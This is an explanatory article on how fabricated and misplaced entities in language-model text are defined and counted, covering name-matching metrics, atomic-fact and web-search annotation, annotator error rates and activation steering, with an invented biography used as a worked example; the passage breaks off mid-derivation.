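# Measuring fabricated entities in open-ended text, and whether steering reduces them

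## Entities, hallucination and steering: the basic ideas

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. This process doesn't check the text against a record of facts, so long answers can contain names, dates, places and references that no record supports, such as a book nobody wrote or a real university that the person in question never attended. Researchers call these errors hallucinations and have tried to count them and, more recently, to reduce them by altering the numbers inside the network while it runs, a technique called steering.

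Fabricated entities are hardest to count in open-ended generation, where many different answers would be acceptable, as in a biography or an explanation. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) distinguishes this from directed generation, where the output is a constrained transformation of the input, as in translation or summarisation. A checker can compare a translation with the original sentence, but two good biographies of the same person may have almost no sentences in common, so the checker has to break the text into pieces and look them up. Open-ended writing also includes stories, where an invented name is not an error, but the concern here is writing that a reader will take as fact.

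### Errors against a source, errors against the world

In text generation, the word "hallucination" first became common for tasks that come with a source document. The standard definition, from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), is output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. Hallucinations are intrinsic if they contradict the source, as when a news report dates the first approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. They are extrinsic if the source neither supports nor refutes them, in which case they may still be true. For example, a summary of a report on Covid-19 vaccines might add that China has already begun clinical trials when the report doesn't mention China.

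Because of that possibility, researchers distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, imagines a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. Copying the name from the passage is faithful but gives the wrong answer. A newer name may be correct, but the passage does not support it. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a model is given a text that dates Google's founding to 2001. If it answers 1998, it is right about the company but unfaithful to the text. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) applies the same distinction to individual named entities in a summary. It sorts them first by whether the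 source implies them and then, for those it does not imply, by whether they are true anyway.

A request for a biography usually comes with no source, so the answer has to be checked against something else. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, use world knowledge, which in practice means the web documents that a search algorithm ranks as most relevant to a statement. They define a hallucination as a factual error or an unverified statement. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to this and define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. They treat correctness about the world as a separate matter. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 still gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Games in Paris. The answer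 is out of date but consistent with the training data, so they count it as a failure of factuality, not as a hallucination. By their definition, a model does hallucinate if it describes the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, since no training data could have supported the description.

Their argument matters in practice because the two faults need different remedies. Declining to answer when uncertain prevents hallucinations without adding knowledge, while fetching documents adds knowledge. A single score would not show which remedy a model needs. The definition is hard to apply, however, because few people outside AI laboratories can search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues build their own tests from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*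 (2026) raises a similar problem with well-known question sets, since researchers have generally not established that a model could answer every question from its training data. Studies that label individual entities in long text mostly avoid this problem by checking them against real-world facts, and the terms below follow that approach.

### Fabricated and misplaced entities

An entity here is a checkable item in a text: a person, place, organisation, date, number or citation. It is supported if the evidence consulted confirms its use in the text. A hallucinated entity is either fabricated, meaning that it does not exist, like an invented person or paper, or misplaced, meaning that it exists but appears in a false statement.

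Published taxonomies make this distinction under various names. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) gave annotators "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" as an example of an entity error. Berlin is real, and replacing it with Paris corrects the sentence. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) puts the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone under a similar heading. Mishra and colleagues have a separate category, "invented", for things that do not exist, such as a famous "airplane kick" credited to the footballer Lionel Messi. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also have a category for fabricated entities, and a separate one, fictional attribution, for invented quotations or claims about real people that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove. Fictional attribution does not fit either term well, because nobody has shown the statement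 to be false.

Invented entities are harder to check than wrong ones. One reference book can confirm where the Eiffel Tower stands, but to conclude that a book does not exist, a checker has to search several sources and find nothing, which is weaker evidence than a contradiction. The distinction also affects error counts. In the answers that Mishra and colleagues annotated, from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models of 2023, wrong entities that could be replaced with the right ones made up 48.3% of the errors, and invented things made up 14.1%. A study of those answers that counted only non-existent things would have missed the largest class of error. These models are long out of date, and the shares may have changed.

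Studies differ on this. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, instruct their automatic annotator to check that each entity exists and is correct in its context, so their count includes both fabricated and misplaced entities. They write of "fabricated" dates as well as names, but a wrong year is strictly a misplaced entity, because the year itself exists.

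### Text A

Text A is an invented example to illustrate the terms. It is a model's biography of a botanist, Ingrid Solvang, who is also invented. Suppose that she lived and that a reliable reference article records her life. The biography has 20 entities, of which 15 are supported, 2 are fabricated and 3 are misplaced. Her own name is not counted because the user's request supplied it. Three sentences from the biography follow, with the entities in bold.

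> Ingrid Solvang was born in **Bergen** on **12 May 1921**. She studied botany at the **University of Oslo**, took her doctorate in **1952** and spent several summers collecting mosses on **Svalbard** before she joined the **Tromsø Museum**. Her handbook ***Mosses of the Northern Fjords*** won the **Halvard Medal**, and the **Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters** elected her a member in **1968**.

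| Entity | Label | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen | misplaced | a real city; her birthplace was Trondheim |
| 12 May 1921 | supported | her date of birth |
| University of Oslo | supported | she studied there |
| 1952 | misplaced | she took her doctorate in 1950 |
| Svalbard | supported | she collected there |
| Tromsø Museum | supported | she worked there |
| *Mosses of the Northern Fjords* | fabricated | no such book exists |
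| Halvard Medal | fabricated | no such medal exists |
| 1968 | supported | a learned society did elect her that year |
| Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters | misplaced | a real body; the society was the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences and Letters |

The remaining ten entities, in the rest of the biography, are all supported. Text A has an entity hallucination rate (hallucinated entities divided by all entities counted) of 5 in 20, or 25%. Counting only fabricated entities as hallucinated would give a rate of 10%.

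### Why researchers count entities

Many methods for checking long text, such as FActScore and SAFE, break an answer into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each, and look for evidence on every one. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit of splitting sentences this way with an example from a ChatGPT biography: "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." The sentence yields two atomic facts, a true one about the date and a false one about the town, which a single verdict on the whole sentence would not distinguish. Yeh and colleagues then map the two verdicts back to the original wording, so the date and the town get separate labels.

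Obeso and colleagues label the entities directly because rewriting an answer as claims makes it unclear which of the model's tokens each verdict applies to, and because the rewriting cannot begin until a sentence is complete. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, as "Halvard Medal" does in Text A, so a detector can score it as it appears, using the numbers inside the network at those tokens. An intervention meant to prevent the error needs the score that early.

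The number of entities in a text still depends on how they are defined. Obeso and colleagues ask for items such as names, dates, quantities and citations, and half of the spans they extracted from one model's answers are five tokens or shorter. Yeh and colleagues treat any meaningful unit as an entity, including "strategic thinking", and their labels extend to words such as "on". Their 157 biographies average 120 entities of 1.63 words each, or nearly 200 words per biography, which is probably most of the text. Text A would have the same errors but a much lower error rate if it were segmented this way.

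Some false statements contain no false entity. Another of the annotators' examples in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* is "Barack Obama is the wife of Michelle Obama". Both people are real and they are married, but the word "wife" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues regard this as the core limitation of their approach, since many factual errors involve a wrong relation between real things. If Text A described Solvang as the founder of the Tromsø Museum, when she only worked there, one annotator might mark the museum as misplaced, another might mark the whole clause, and a third might mark nothing.

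The automatic annotator of Obeso and colleagues sometimes marks a whole clause rather than just an entity. One of its longer spans is "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson", which names a real senator and a real chamber. But nine in ten spans are 13 tokens or shorter. The method relies on the expectation that an incorrect claim will typically contain a fabricated or misused entity. This seems reasonable for biographies but less so for explanations of causes, where most of the content is about how things are connected.

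### Hidden states and the steering equation

A language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. Each layer of the network then revises that vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. A detector takes hidden states as input, and an intervention changes them. After the last layer, the network converts the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. When Text A has reached "Ingrid Solvang was born in", the hidden states at "in" determine how likely "Bergen" is compared with "Trondheim".

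Steering changes hidden states while the model runs and leaves its trained weights alone. The basic operation is an addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, v is a direction (a vector with as many entries as h), and α is a number that sets the strength. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0, 1, −1) and α = 2, then h′ = (2, 1, −1.5). The later layers compute from h′ instead of h, which shifts the probabilities of the next token. A negative α moves the state the opposite way. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which studies how a model chooses whether to call a software tool, adds the vector to inject the concept and subtracts it to suppress the concept, at strengths of 4, 8 and 12.

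Researchers usually obtain v from one of three sources:

- **A difference of average activations:** they run the model on texts that show a property and on texts that lack it, and subtract the second group's mean hidden state from the first's.
- **A probe's weights:** they train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states, and use as v the weights that best separate the two groups.
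- **A sparse autoencoder latent:** they train a second network to rebuild each hidden state from a few active members of a very large set of learned directions, called latents and often tied to a recognisable concept, and take one of those directions as v.

The recipes differ in how much data and training they need, and they are sometimes combined. A difference of activations can come from a single pair of prompts, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes, or from many; *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 positive and 50 negative samples. One method aimed at truthfulness combines probes with a difference of averages. It trains a probe on every attention head (a component that draws information from earlier tokens), keeps the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and shifts those heads along a difference of averages. Using a published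 sparse autoencoder requires little further training. *EasySteer* (2025) looks up a latent by its description and takes v from one column of the autoencoder's decoder matrix.

The equation doesn't specify where or how often to apply the change. An edit at the last token of the prompt directly affects the first token of the answer, and its effect on the rest depends on how the computation at later tokens uses the altered state. An edit at every new token acts directly throughout the answer. The choice makes little difference for a one-word answer, but it can matter for a biography, which runs to hundreds of tokens.

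A direction that predicts a property need not control it either. Huang treats a successful probe only as a candidate for intervention and recommends comparing its direction with random directions of the same size, to check whether any disturbance that large has the same effect. For example, if v is computed from supported and hallucinated entities across many biographies, the hallucinated entities may also tend to be more obscure and specific. Moving hidden states towards the supported side could then make the model more accurate, or only make it vaguer.

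Suppose a steered model writes Solvang's biography again. It might give Trondheim, 1950 and the right society, drop the book and the medal, and keep all 15 supported entities. It might write a short paragraph with six of the supported entities and no other entities. Or it might abstain, which can mean withholding a single detail such as the birthplace or, as we assume here, declining the whole request. None of these outputs contains a false entity. Retention is the share of the original model's supported entities that survive the intervention, and for these outputs it is 15 of 15, 6 of 15 and zero. A study of steering therefore has to check, in the same text, whether there are fewer false entities than before and whether the true ones are still there.

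## Matching names against a reference document

The cheapest way to label the entities in a text is to extract its names automatically and look for each one in a document about the same subject. Any name missing from the document counts as hallucinated. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to open-ended writing with the FactualityPrompts benchmark. The method needs no human annotators, so it can score many thousands of texts. But a name missing from the document may still be correct, and the text may use a name found there in a false statement, so the measured hallucination rate can differ considerably from the true rate.

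### Origins in summarisation

The obvious reference for checking a summary is its source document. In 2019, Ben Goodrich and colleagues proposed comparing whole claims. According to *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), their metric represents claims as triplets of subject, relation and object, and computes the share of the summary's triplets that match those of the source. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), Nan, Nallapati and colleagues compared only names, because they considered the tools for extracting relations too inaccurate for practical use.

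They used the open-source library spaCy for named-entity recognition, which marks the names in a text and assigns each a type, such as person or organisation. Their score, precision-source, is the share of names in the summary that have a match in the source. In one example, a model summarised a news report about a coffee study in Italy and the Netherlands and added a comparison with "the UK", which the report never mentioned.

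Nan and colleagues also applied the score to the human-written summaries in three news datasets. In one of them, XSUM, only about 79% of the names had a match, so the score would count about a fifth of the names in professionally written sentences as hallucinated. XSUM uses the first sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source, and journalists often put a name in the first sentence and don't repeat it. *Hallucinated but Factual!* similarly found that more than half of the entities labelled as hallucinated in machine-written summaries were factual.

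Nan and colleagues tested the tools by checking ten human-written summaries by hand, and found no mistakes in recognition or matching. That is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all summaries contained a mistake, there would be about a one in eighteen chance of finding none in ten.

### FactualityPrompts, step by step

Lee and colleagues kept the recogniser but replaced the source document with a Wikipedia page. Their prompts come from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of short claims that annotators wrote by paraphrasing or altering Wikipedia sentences. They used 8,000 claims that Wikipedia supports and 8,000 that it refutes, averaging nine or ten tokens. One true claim is "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath." The false claims test whether a model carries on from a mistake in its input.

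The model continues the prompt for up to 150 tokens. A filter then discards any sentence that has no named entity, contains "I", "we" or "us", or has a question mark, because such sentences are unlikely to contain checkable facts. This removes small talk, but it also removes some false statements. For example, after a false prompt about cancer and alcohol, the largest model in the study wrote that eating too much red meat can prevent cancer. That sentence isn't counted because it has no named entity.

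Next, spaCy marks the named entities in what remains, and a program looks for each of them on the Wikipedia page that FEVER's annotators had linked to the claim. Using their link avoids the risk of fetching the wrong page. The published code of Lee and colleagues uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so a name that entered the encyclopedia later also counts as absent. The named-entity error is

NE_ER = |entities absent from the page| / |all entities detected|

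The matching rule is lenient. An entity of several words matches if any part of it appears on the page, other than a word such as "the". Lee and colleagues took this rule from Nan and colleagues so that "Obama" would match "Barack Hussein Obama II".

NE_ER does not check the claims made about names, so Lee and colleagues added a second measure, the entailment ratio. For each continuation, a program retrieves two sentences from the page, one by weighted word overlap and one by similarity of sentence vectors. A classifier then labels the continuation as entailed by this evidence, contradicted by it, or neither.

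Entail_R = |continuations that the evidence entails| / |all continuations|

This can catch a misplaced entity that NE_ER misses. Bergen passes the name check if it appears anywhere on Text A's reference page, but a sentence that gives Trondheim as Solvang's birthplace does not entail that she was born in Bergen. The measure also counts a true statement against the model whenever the two retrieved sentences don't cover it.

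### Agreement with human judgement

To validate both measures, Lee and colleagues had three people each check the same 200 continuations against Wikipedia and label them factual or non-factual. Two were paid crowd workers, and the third was one of the authors, whom the paper calls the expert. NE_ER correlated at −0.77 with the expert's labels (negative because more errors should mean less factual text) and at −0.46 with the majority vote of all three. The entailment ratio's correlations were 0.81 and 0.47.

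The expert's label is one of the three votes, so the majority can differ from the expert only where both crowd workers disagreed with that label. The drop from −0.77 to −0.46 suggests this happened fairly often. The expert spent more time on each text and may well have been right. But the expert also helped to design the metric, and the −0.77 figure depends on that one person's judgement.

The labels also apply to whole continuations, so a correlation with them shows that texts with a high NE_ER tend to be less factual, but not that the flagged names are the false ones.

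### Text A through the metric

Suppose the metric checks Text A against a Wikipedia page that is shorter than the reference article used for the earlier labels. Assume the recogniser finds the same 20 entities counted before and, for now, that only whole names match. The three misplaced names all appear on the page in other contexts, because Solvang lectured in Bergen, led an expedition in 1952 and published a paper with the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters. Four supported names are missing. The page uses the older name Spitsbergen for Svalbard and omits the other three.

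| True label | On the page | Absent from the page |
|---|---|---|
| supported | 11 | 4 |
| misplaced | 3 | 0 |
| fabricated | 0 | 2 |

NE_ER is 6/20, or 30%, and the true entity hallucination rate is 25%. The two rates are close even though 4 of the 6 flags are wrong and the metric misses 3 of the 5 errors.

The lenient matching rule brings NE_ER closer to the true rate but makes the individual labels less accurate. A page about a moss specialist will almost certainly contain the word "mosses", so the invented book *Mosses of the Northern Fjords* now passes. If nothing else changes, NE_ER falls to 5/20, which is the true rate, but only one of the five flags (the Halvard Medal) is correct.

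Now suppose a steered model writes the same biography without the four supported names that the page lacks. With whole-name matching, NE_ER drops from 30% to 2/16, or 12.5%. The true rate rises from 25% to 5/16, or about 31%, because all five errors remain among fewer entities. This could easily happen, since a short page is most likely to omit obscure details, and a cautious model may drop the same ones.

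### Model size, sampling and training

Lee and colleagues used the metric to compare five pretrained models, which had been trained only to continue text. They tried greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to p, here 0.9. The table gives selected results for the true prompts. Repetition is their measure of continuations that end in a loop, and diversity is the share of four-token sequences that are distinct.

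| Model and method | NE_ER | Entailment ratio | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126M parameters, nucleus | 63.69% | 0.94% | 0.58% | 0.90 |
| 530B, nucleus | 33.30% | 11.80% | 0.13% | 0.90 |
| 530B, greedy | 20.85% | 31.94% | 15.88% | 0.08 |
| 530B, changed training, nucleus | 18.3% | 19.3% | 0.1% | 0.68 |
| 530B, changed training and sampling | 14.5% | 25.5% | 0.2% | 0.33 |

These figures date from 2022. Within that family of models, larger models mentioned fewer entities that were missing from the reference page. Their entailment ratio was also higher, so the trend is less likely to result from name matching alone.

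Greedy decoding cut the 530B model's NE_ER from 33.30% to 20.85%, but repetition rose from 0.13% to 15.88%. After a prompt about the colonisation of San Francisco, the model named the Presidio and the Mission San Francisco de Asís, then repeated a sentence about the Mission until it ran out of space. Part of the improvement may come from introducing fewer new names that could be wrong, although the higher entailment ratio suggests that greedy decoding also chose correct words more often. *REAL Sampling* (2024) proposes another sampling method and, on the same prompts, reports slightly better factuality than greedy decoding in some settings.

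Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise. They reasoned that almost any opening of a sentence can lead to a true statement, while only a few words near the end will keep it true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the nucleus as a sentence goes on:

p_t = max{ω, p × λ^(t−1)}

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the nucleus shrinks, and ω is a lower limit. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the value is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and about 0.59 for the fifth, and it reaches the limit of 0.3 at the twelfth. It resets to 0.9 at the start of each sentence. In a 1.3B model, these settings lowered NE_ER from 52.4% to 42.1%, close to the 39.9% from greedy decoding, and repetition was 7.1%, compared with 33.1% for greedy decoding.

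The larger gain came from training. Further training of the 1.3B model on ordinary Wikipedia text barely changed NE_ER, which went from 42.1% to 42.7% with factual-nucleus sampling. Lee and colleagues then put the page's title in front of every sentence, so that "He previously served as a U.S. senator" came with the person's name, and NE_ER fell to 27.6%. Also training only on the second half of each sentence lowered it to 23.6%. The same training and sampling lowered the 530B model's NE_ER from 33.3% to 14.5%.

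It is unclear how much of that fall reflects greater accuracy, because Wikipedia supplied both the training text and the pages used for checking. The model may have learned more facts, but it may also have learned to stay on the page's subject and use the page's names, which lowers NE_ER too. Diversity also fell, from 0.90 to 0.33. Among the versions of the 530B model, the retrained one has the lowest NE_ER, but the original with greedy decoding has the highest entailment ratio. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (2024), which uses the benchmark to compare decoding methods, describes NE_ER more cautiously as a ratio of "potential" hallucinated entities and plots it against diversity.

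### Where the matching fails

Named-entity recognition limits the count because only the entities it picks out are matched. Nan and colleagues kept seven of spaCy's types, including people, organisations, places and events, and left out dates, times and numerals because writers express them in too many ways. With that list, the count for Text A would omit its three dates and the book title, which include one misplaced entity and one fabricated one. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) tests models that turn tables and other structured data into sentences, and its overlap score covers only people, locations and organisations. Obeso and colleagues chose a looser definition of an entity for their annotator partly because a rigid set of types would miss errors.

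Some false statements also contain too few names for the method to check. Lee and colleagues give the example "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister". Apart from the actor's own name, a recogniser would probably pick out only "Lutheran", and whether that word appears in the reference document has little to do with his father's job.

Aliases cause both false rejections and false matches. A strict rule rejects "Svalbard" when the page has only "Spitsbergen", while a lenient one accepts "Michelle Obama" on any page that mentions Barack Obama. In one real output, the retrained 530B model set the television comedy *Modern Family* in "the fictional suburban town of Dunphy, California". Dunphy is the surname of one of the families in the series, so a page that lists the characters would match the invented town.

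Incomplete references are probably the largest problem for open-ended text, because the text can move to a different subject. Given a prompt about the ruins of Pompeii, the retrained model also described museums in Naples, including the Museo di Capodimonte. The museum is real, but a page about Pompeii is unlikely to mention it.

Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024), in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, give an idea of how large the effect can be in a different task, extracting facts from documents. When they checked a program's extractions against a dataset that listed about 12 facts per document, 67.5% counted as correct. Against a later version of the dataset that listed about 35, 94.9% did. They think most of the difference came from correct extractions that were missing from the first list. No biography has a complete list of this kind,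 so some later annotators search the web instead of relying on one page.

### String matching in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use string matching when the reference is complete by design. *SEER* (2025) tests whether models can pick out the passages of a text that express an emotion. Each answer should be an exact quotation, so a passage that doesn't appear in the source, even when capitalization and punctuation are ignored, is certainly an error. On one task, three small models returned such passages 12.3% to 16.3% of the time.

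*Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification* (Lamelas, 2026) counts an entity as hallucinated if it appears in the output but not in the input. This is reasonable for tasks that should keep the meaning of a sentence, although correcting the spelling of a name would also count as an error. The reported rate is the share of outputs with at least one new entity, so it is not comparable with NE_ER. Text A as a whole would count as one bad output out of one.

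Summarisation researchers now tend to combine name matching with other checks. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, still use spaCy and case-insensitive matching, and they expand acronyms so that "WHO" matches "World Health Organization". They score relations and quantities separately. Their quantity check accepts numbers within 5% of the source, which suits rounded figures. That tolerance would allow a year to be wrong by almost a century, but they have a separate rule for dates. Across 16 summarisation systems, the entity score alone correlated with human judgement at 0.58 and the combined score at 0.66. With so few systems, the difference may be due to chance.

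This method works better for software packages than for almost anything else in open-ended output, because public registries list every package that a standard install command can fetch. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) had five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 write code for about 40,000 programming prompts each, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Attackers can register one of these nonexistent names and wait for someone to install the package.

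Earlier versions of the study used package lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages, and treated the names in import statements as package names. These can differ. For example, Python programmers install "opencv-python" but import "cv2". In November 2026, Churilov replaced the lists with checks of the live registries and corrected the mismatched names. Every model's measured fabrication rate fell by about a fifth, and the number of names that all five models had invented fell from 127 to 104. He also compared each package's creation date with when the model wrote the name, because a package registered afterwards would otherwise make an invented name look real.

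Checking a name against a complete registry shows whether the thing exists, but not whether it is the right one. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) measures existence and correctness separately. Its systems assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts, to terms in clinical notes. When the study's own specialised system received the exact position of each term, none of its codes were invented, but only 87.84% were correct. The other 12% or so were real codes for the wrong concept, so looking them up in the catalogue would not have revealed any of the errors.

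## Checking each entity by web search

Judging whether a real name belongs in its sentence requires reading the sources, and in recent studies a second language model with a search engine usually does this. The model can look beyond one reference page and recognise Svalbard and Spitsbergen as the same place. But it also mislabels some entities, and even a modest share of wrong labels can hide most of the effect of an intervention such as steering.

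### Atomic facts

The method began with claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, one of the three, also split each biography into atomic facts, and annotators corrected its lists. A second group of annotators compared each fact with English Wikipedia. A biography's score is

FActScore = |facts that the source supports| / |all facts in the biography|

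A system's score is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not lower it. ChatGPT, then a few months old, scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which searched the web before writing, scored 71.5%.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) restates the definition's three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Real output doesn't always fit them. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that annotators had labelled unsupported. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Seven were missing from the page, which probably would have mentioned them if they were true, such as a film role. Five were opinions, including a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman that the system had copied as fact. Three were annotation errors, one had nothing to do with the person, and in one case Wikipedia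 was inconsistent.

Song, Kim and Iyyer argue in *VeriScore* that FActScore and the later method SAFE are unsuitable for most writing tasks because they treat every claim as verifiable. Counting entities avoids part of this problem, since an opinion often contains no name or date to check.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. A program retrieves Wikipedia passages, and a language model uses them to judge whether the fact is true. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues released SAFE, which uses live search instead of Wikipedia. According to Bang and colleagues, a GPT-3.5 model checks the facts in an answer against Google results. Wei and colleagues also released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and F1@K, a score that accounts for how much an answer covers.

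To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE with Wikipedia in place of Google. Counts from the two versions correlated at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts, so the versions agree less about errors, which a hallucination study needs to count. A correlation can also be high when the totals differ, and it would be perfect if one version always found twice as many errors as the other.

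### Mapping facts back to words

Yeh and colleagues took the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues had already checked and, after leaving out the 26 refusals, built the HalluEntity dataset from the other 157. To turn the verdicts on atomic facts into labels on the original words, they gave GPT-4o each biography, its list of facts and two examples they had labelled by hand, then corrected the output.

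When two facts have the same form, GPT-4o labels the parts that differ, such as the date and the town in the sentence about Ramos Mejia. It treats "born" as true because both facts share it. When no other fact has a matching form, it labels the part of the sentence that it picks as most informative.

In HalluEntity, 15% of the 18,785 labelled units are hallucinated. In the original FActScore annotations of the same biographies, 41.7% of the facts were unsupported or irrelevant. Much of the gap comes from what the two methods count. For example, one hand-labelled two-sentence biography of the actress Marianne McAndrew has eight atomic facts, four of which (50%) are labelled false. Yeh and colleagues divide the same text into 28 units, including three commas, two full stops and words such as "is" and "and", and four of these units (14%) are false.

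The hallucination rate often exceeds 30% among named entities, and it is 36.2% for numbers. People's names are an exception at 13.4%, probably because the prompt supplied the name of the person to write about.

Neutral units are a problem for a study of steering because a model can lower its error rate by adding connecting phrases. If Text A had 100 neutral units as well as its 20 entities, its rate would be 5 in 120, or 4.2%. Adding another 30 neutral units would lower the rate to 3.3% without removing any of the five errors.

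Errors are also spread unevenly within a text. Yeh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 9% among the first six words of a sentence and 36% among the last six. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were less often supported than early ones. Checking only the opening of each answer would therefore save money but underestimate the error rate.

### Labelling entities with a search engine

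HalluEntity depends on facts that people had already checked, so labelling a newly steered text this way would mean repeating that work. Obeso and colleagues needed labels for many thousands of answers to train probes, and automated the whole process.

LongFact's questions often drew vague, generic answers, so Obeso and colleagues built LongFact++, a prompt set about ten times larger. A Claude model generated most of the prompts by proposing 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and 20 questions on each. The researchers added 500 biography prompts from FActScore, about 1,000 requests for text with references, and 500 questions about landmark American court cases. They chose landmark cases because models often refused to answer questions about less famous ones.

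Every prompt ends by asking for as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates. This produces many entities to label. In one model's answers, the most common were dates, people and organisations. The request probably also produces more errors than ordinary questions would, so an error rate measured on these answers may not apply to everyday use.

The annotator is Claude Sonnet 4 with web search. It receives the prompt and the answer, and works in three steps:

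1. It copies out the shortest span of text that contains each entity.
2. It searches the web for evidence about that entity.
3. It labels the span "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information" and adds a short explanation.

A program then looks for each span in the original answer and discards any it cannot match, because the annotator sometimes hallucinates too. In one example, the annotator flagged the size of an investment in Facebook by Accel Partners, a firm the answer didn't mention.

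The instructions tell the annotator to ignore small technicalities and look for things that the model has "clearly bullshitted". But they also tell it to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims, and to choose "Insufficient Information" when it cannot confirm one. Obeso and colleagues count entities with that label as hallucinated.

Counting an entity as hallucinated when a search cannot confirm it is sensible for invented entities such as Text A's Halvard Medal, because a search would find nothing. But if the only record of Solvang's job at the Tromsø Museum were a printed staff list, the search would also find nothing, and the museum would count as hallucinated even though she worked there. The resulting rate therefore includes both errors and true statements that the annotator could not confirm.

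### The audits

Obeso and colleagues first had a human annotator search for evidence on 50 randomly chosen spans without seeing Claude's labels. The annotator agreed with 84% of Claude's labels, though with a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Some disagreement is normal even between people. When Min and colleagues had two annotators label the same facts from ChatGPT's biographies, the two agreed on 90%.

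Agreement is also a weak test when errors are rare. If a tenth of all entities were hallucinated, a program that labelled every entity as supported would agree with a perfect checker 90% of the time. Because the 50 spans all came from the annotator's output, the comparison also could not reveal any errors that the annotator had missed.

A second audit addressed both problems by using texts with known errors. A language model rewrote Wikipedia passages in a conversational style, and a model then inserted subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates, wrong numbers and misattributed quotations. The 100 texts contained 904 of these mistakes. The annotator found 729 of them, or 80.6%. It also flagged 15.8% of the spans it extracted from unchanged parts of the texts.

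The annotator's label was correct whenever one of its spans overlapped an inserted mistake. It apparently never extracted the other 175 mistakes as entities. Its main weakness in this test was therefore missing things that needed checking, which a better search engine would not have fixed.

In a third check, the larger Claude Opus 4 labelled 224 of the same answers. A probe's scores matched Opus 4's labels slightly better than Sonnet 4's. This suggests that the labels do not depend heavily on which of the two models produces them, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

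### How wrong labels change a measured rate

The second audit gives the two numbers needed to estimate the effect of wrong labels. Sensitivity, s, is the share of hallucinated entities that the annotator flags, here 0.806. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of supported entities that it flags by mistake, here 0.158. If t is the true entity hallucination rate, the flagged entities come from two groups: s × t from the hallucinated ones and f × (1 − t) from the supported ones. So

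observed rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

For a true rate of 10%, this gives 0.806 × 0.10 + 0.158 × 0.90 = 0.223. The table shows the result for four true rates.

| True rate | Hallucinated entities flagged, per 100 entities | Supported entities flagged, per 100 entities | Observed rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.1 | 12.6 | 28.8% | 56% |
| 10% | 8.1 | 14.2 | 22.3% | 36% |
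| 5% | 4.0 | 15.0 | 19.0% | 21% |
| 0% | 0 | 15.8 | 15.8% | 0% |

If steering halved the true rate from 10% to 5%, the observed rate would fall only from 22.3% to 19.0%, a relative fall of about 15% that could easily look like a failure. A model that made no errors would still have an observed rate of 15.8%.

Subtracting the equation for one true rate from the equation for another shows how much of a change survives:

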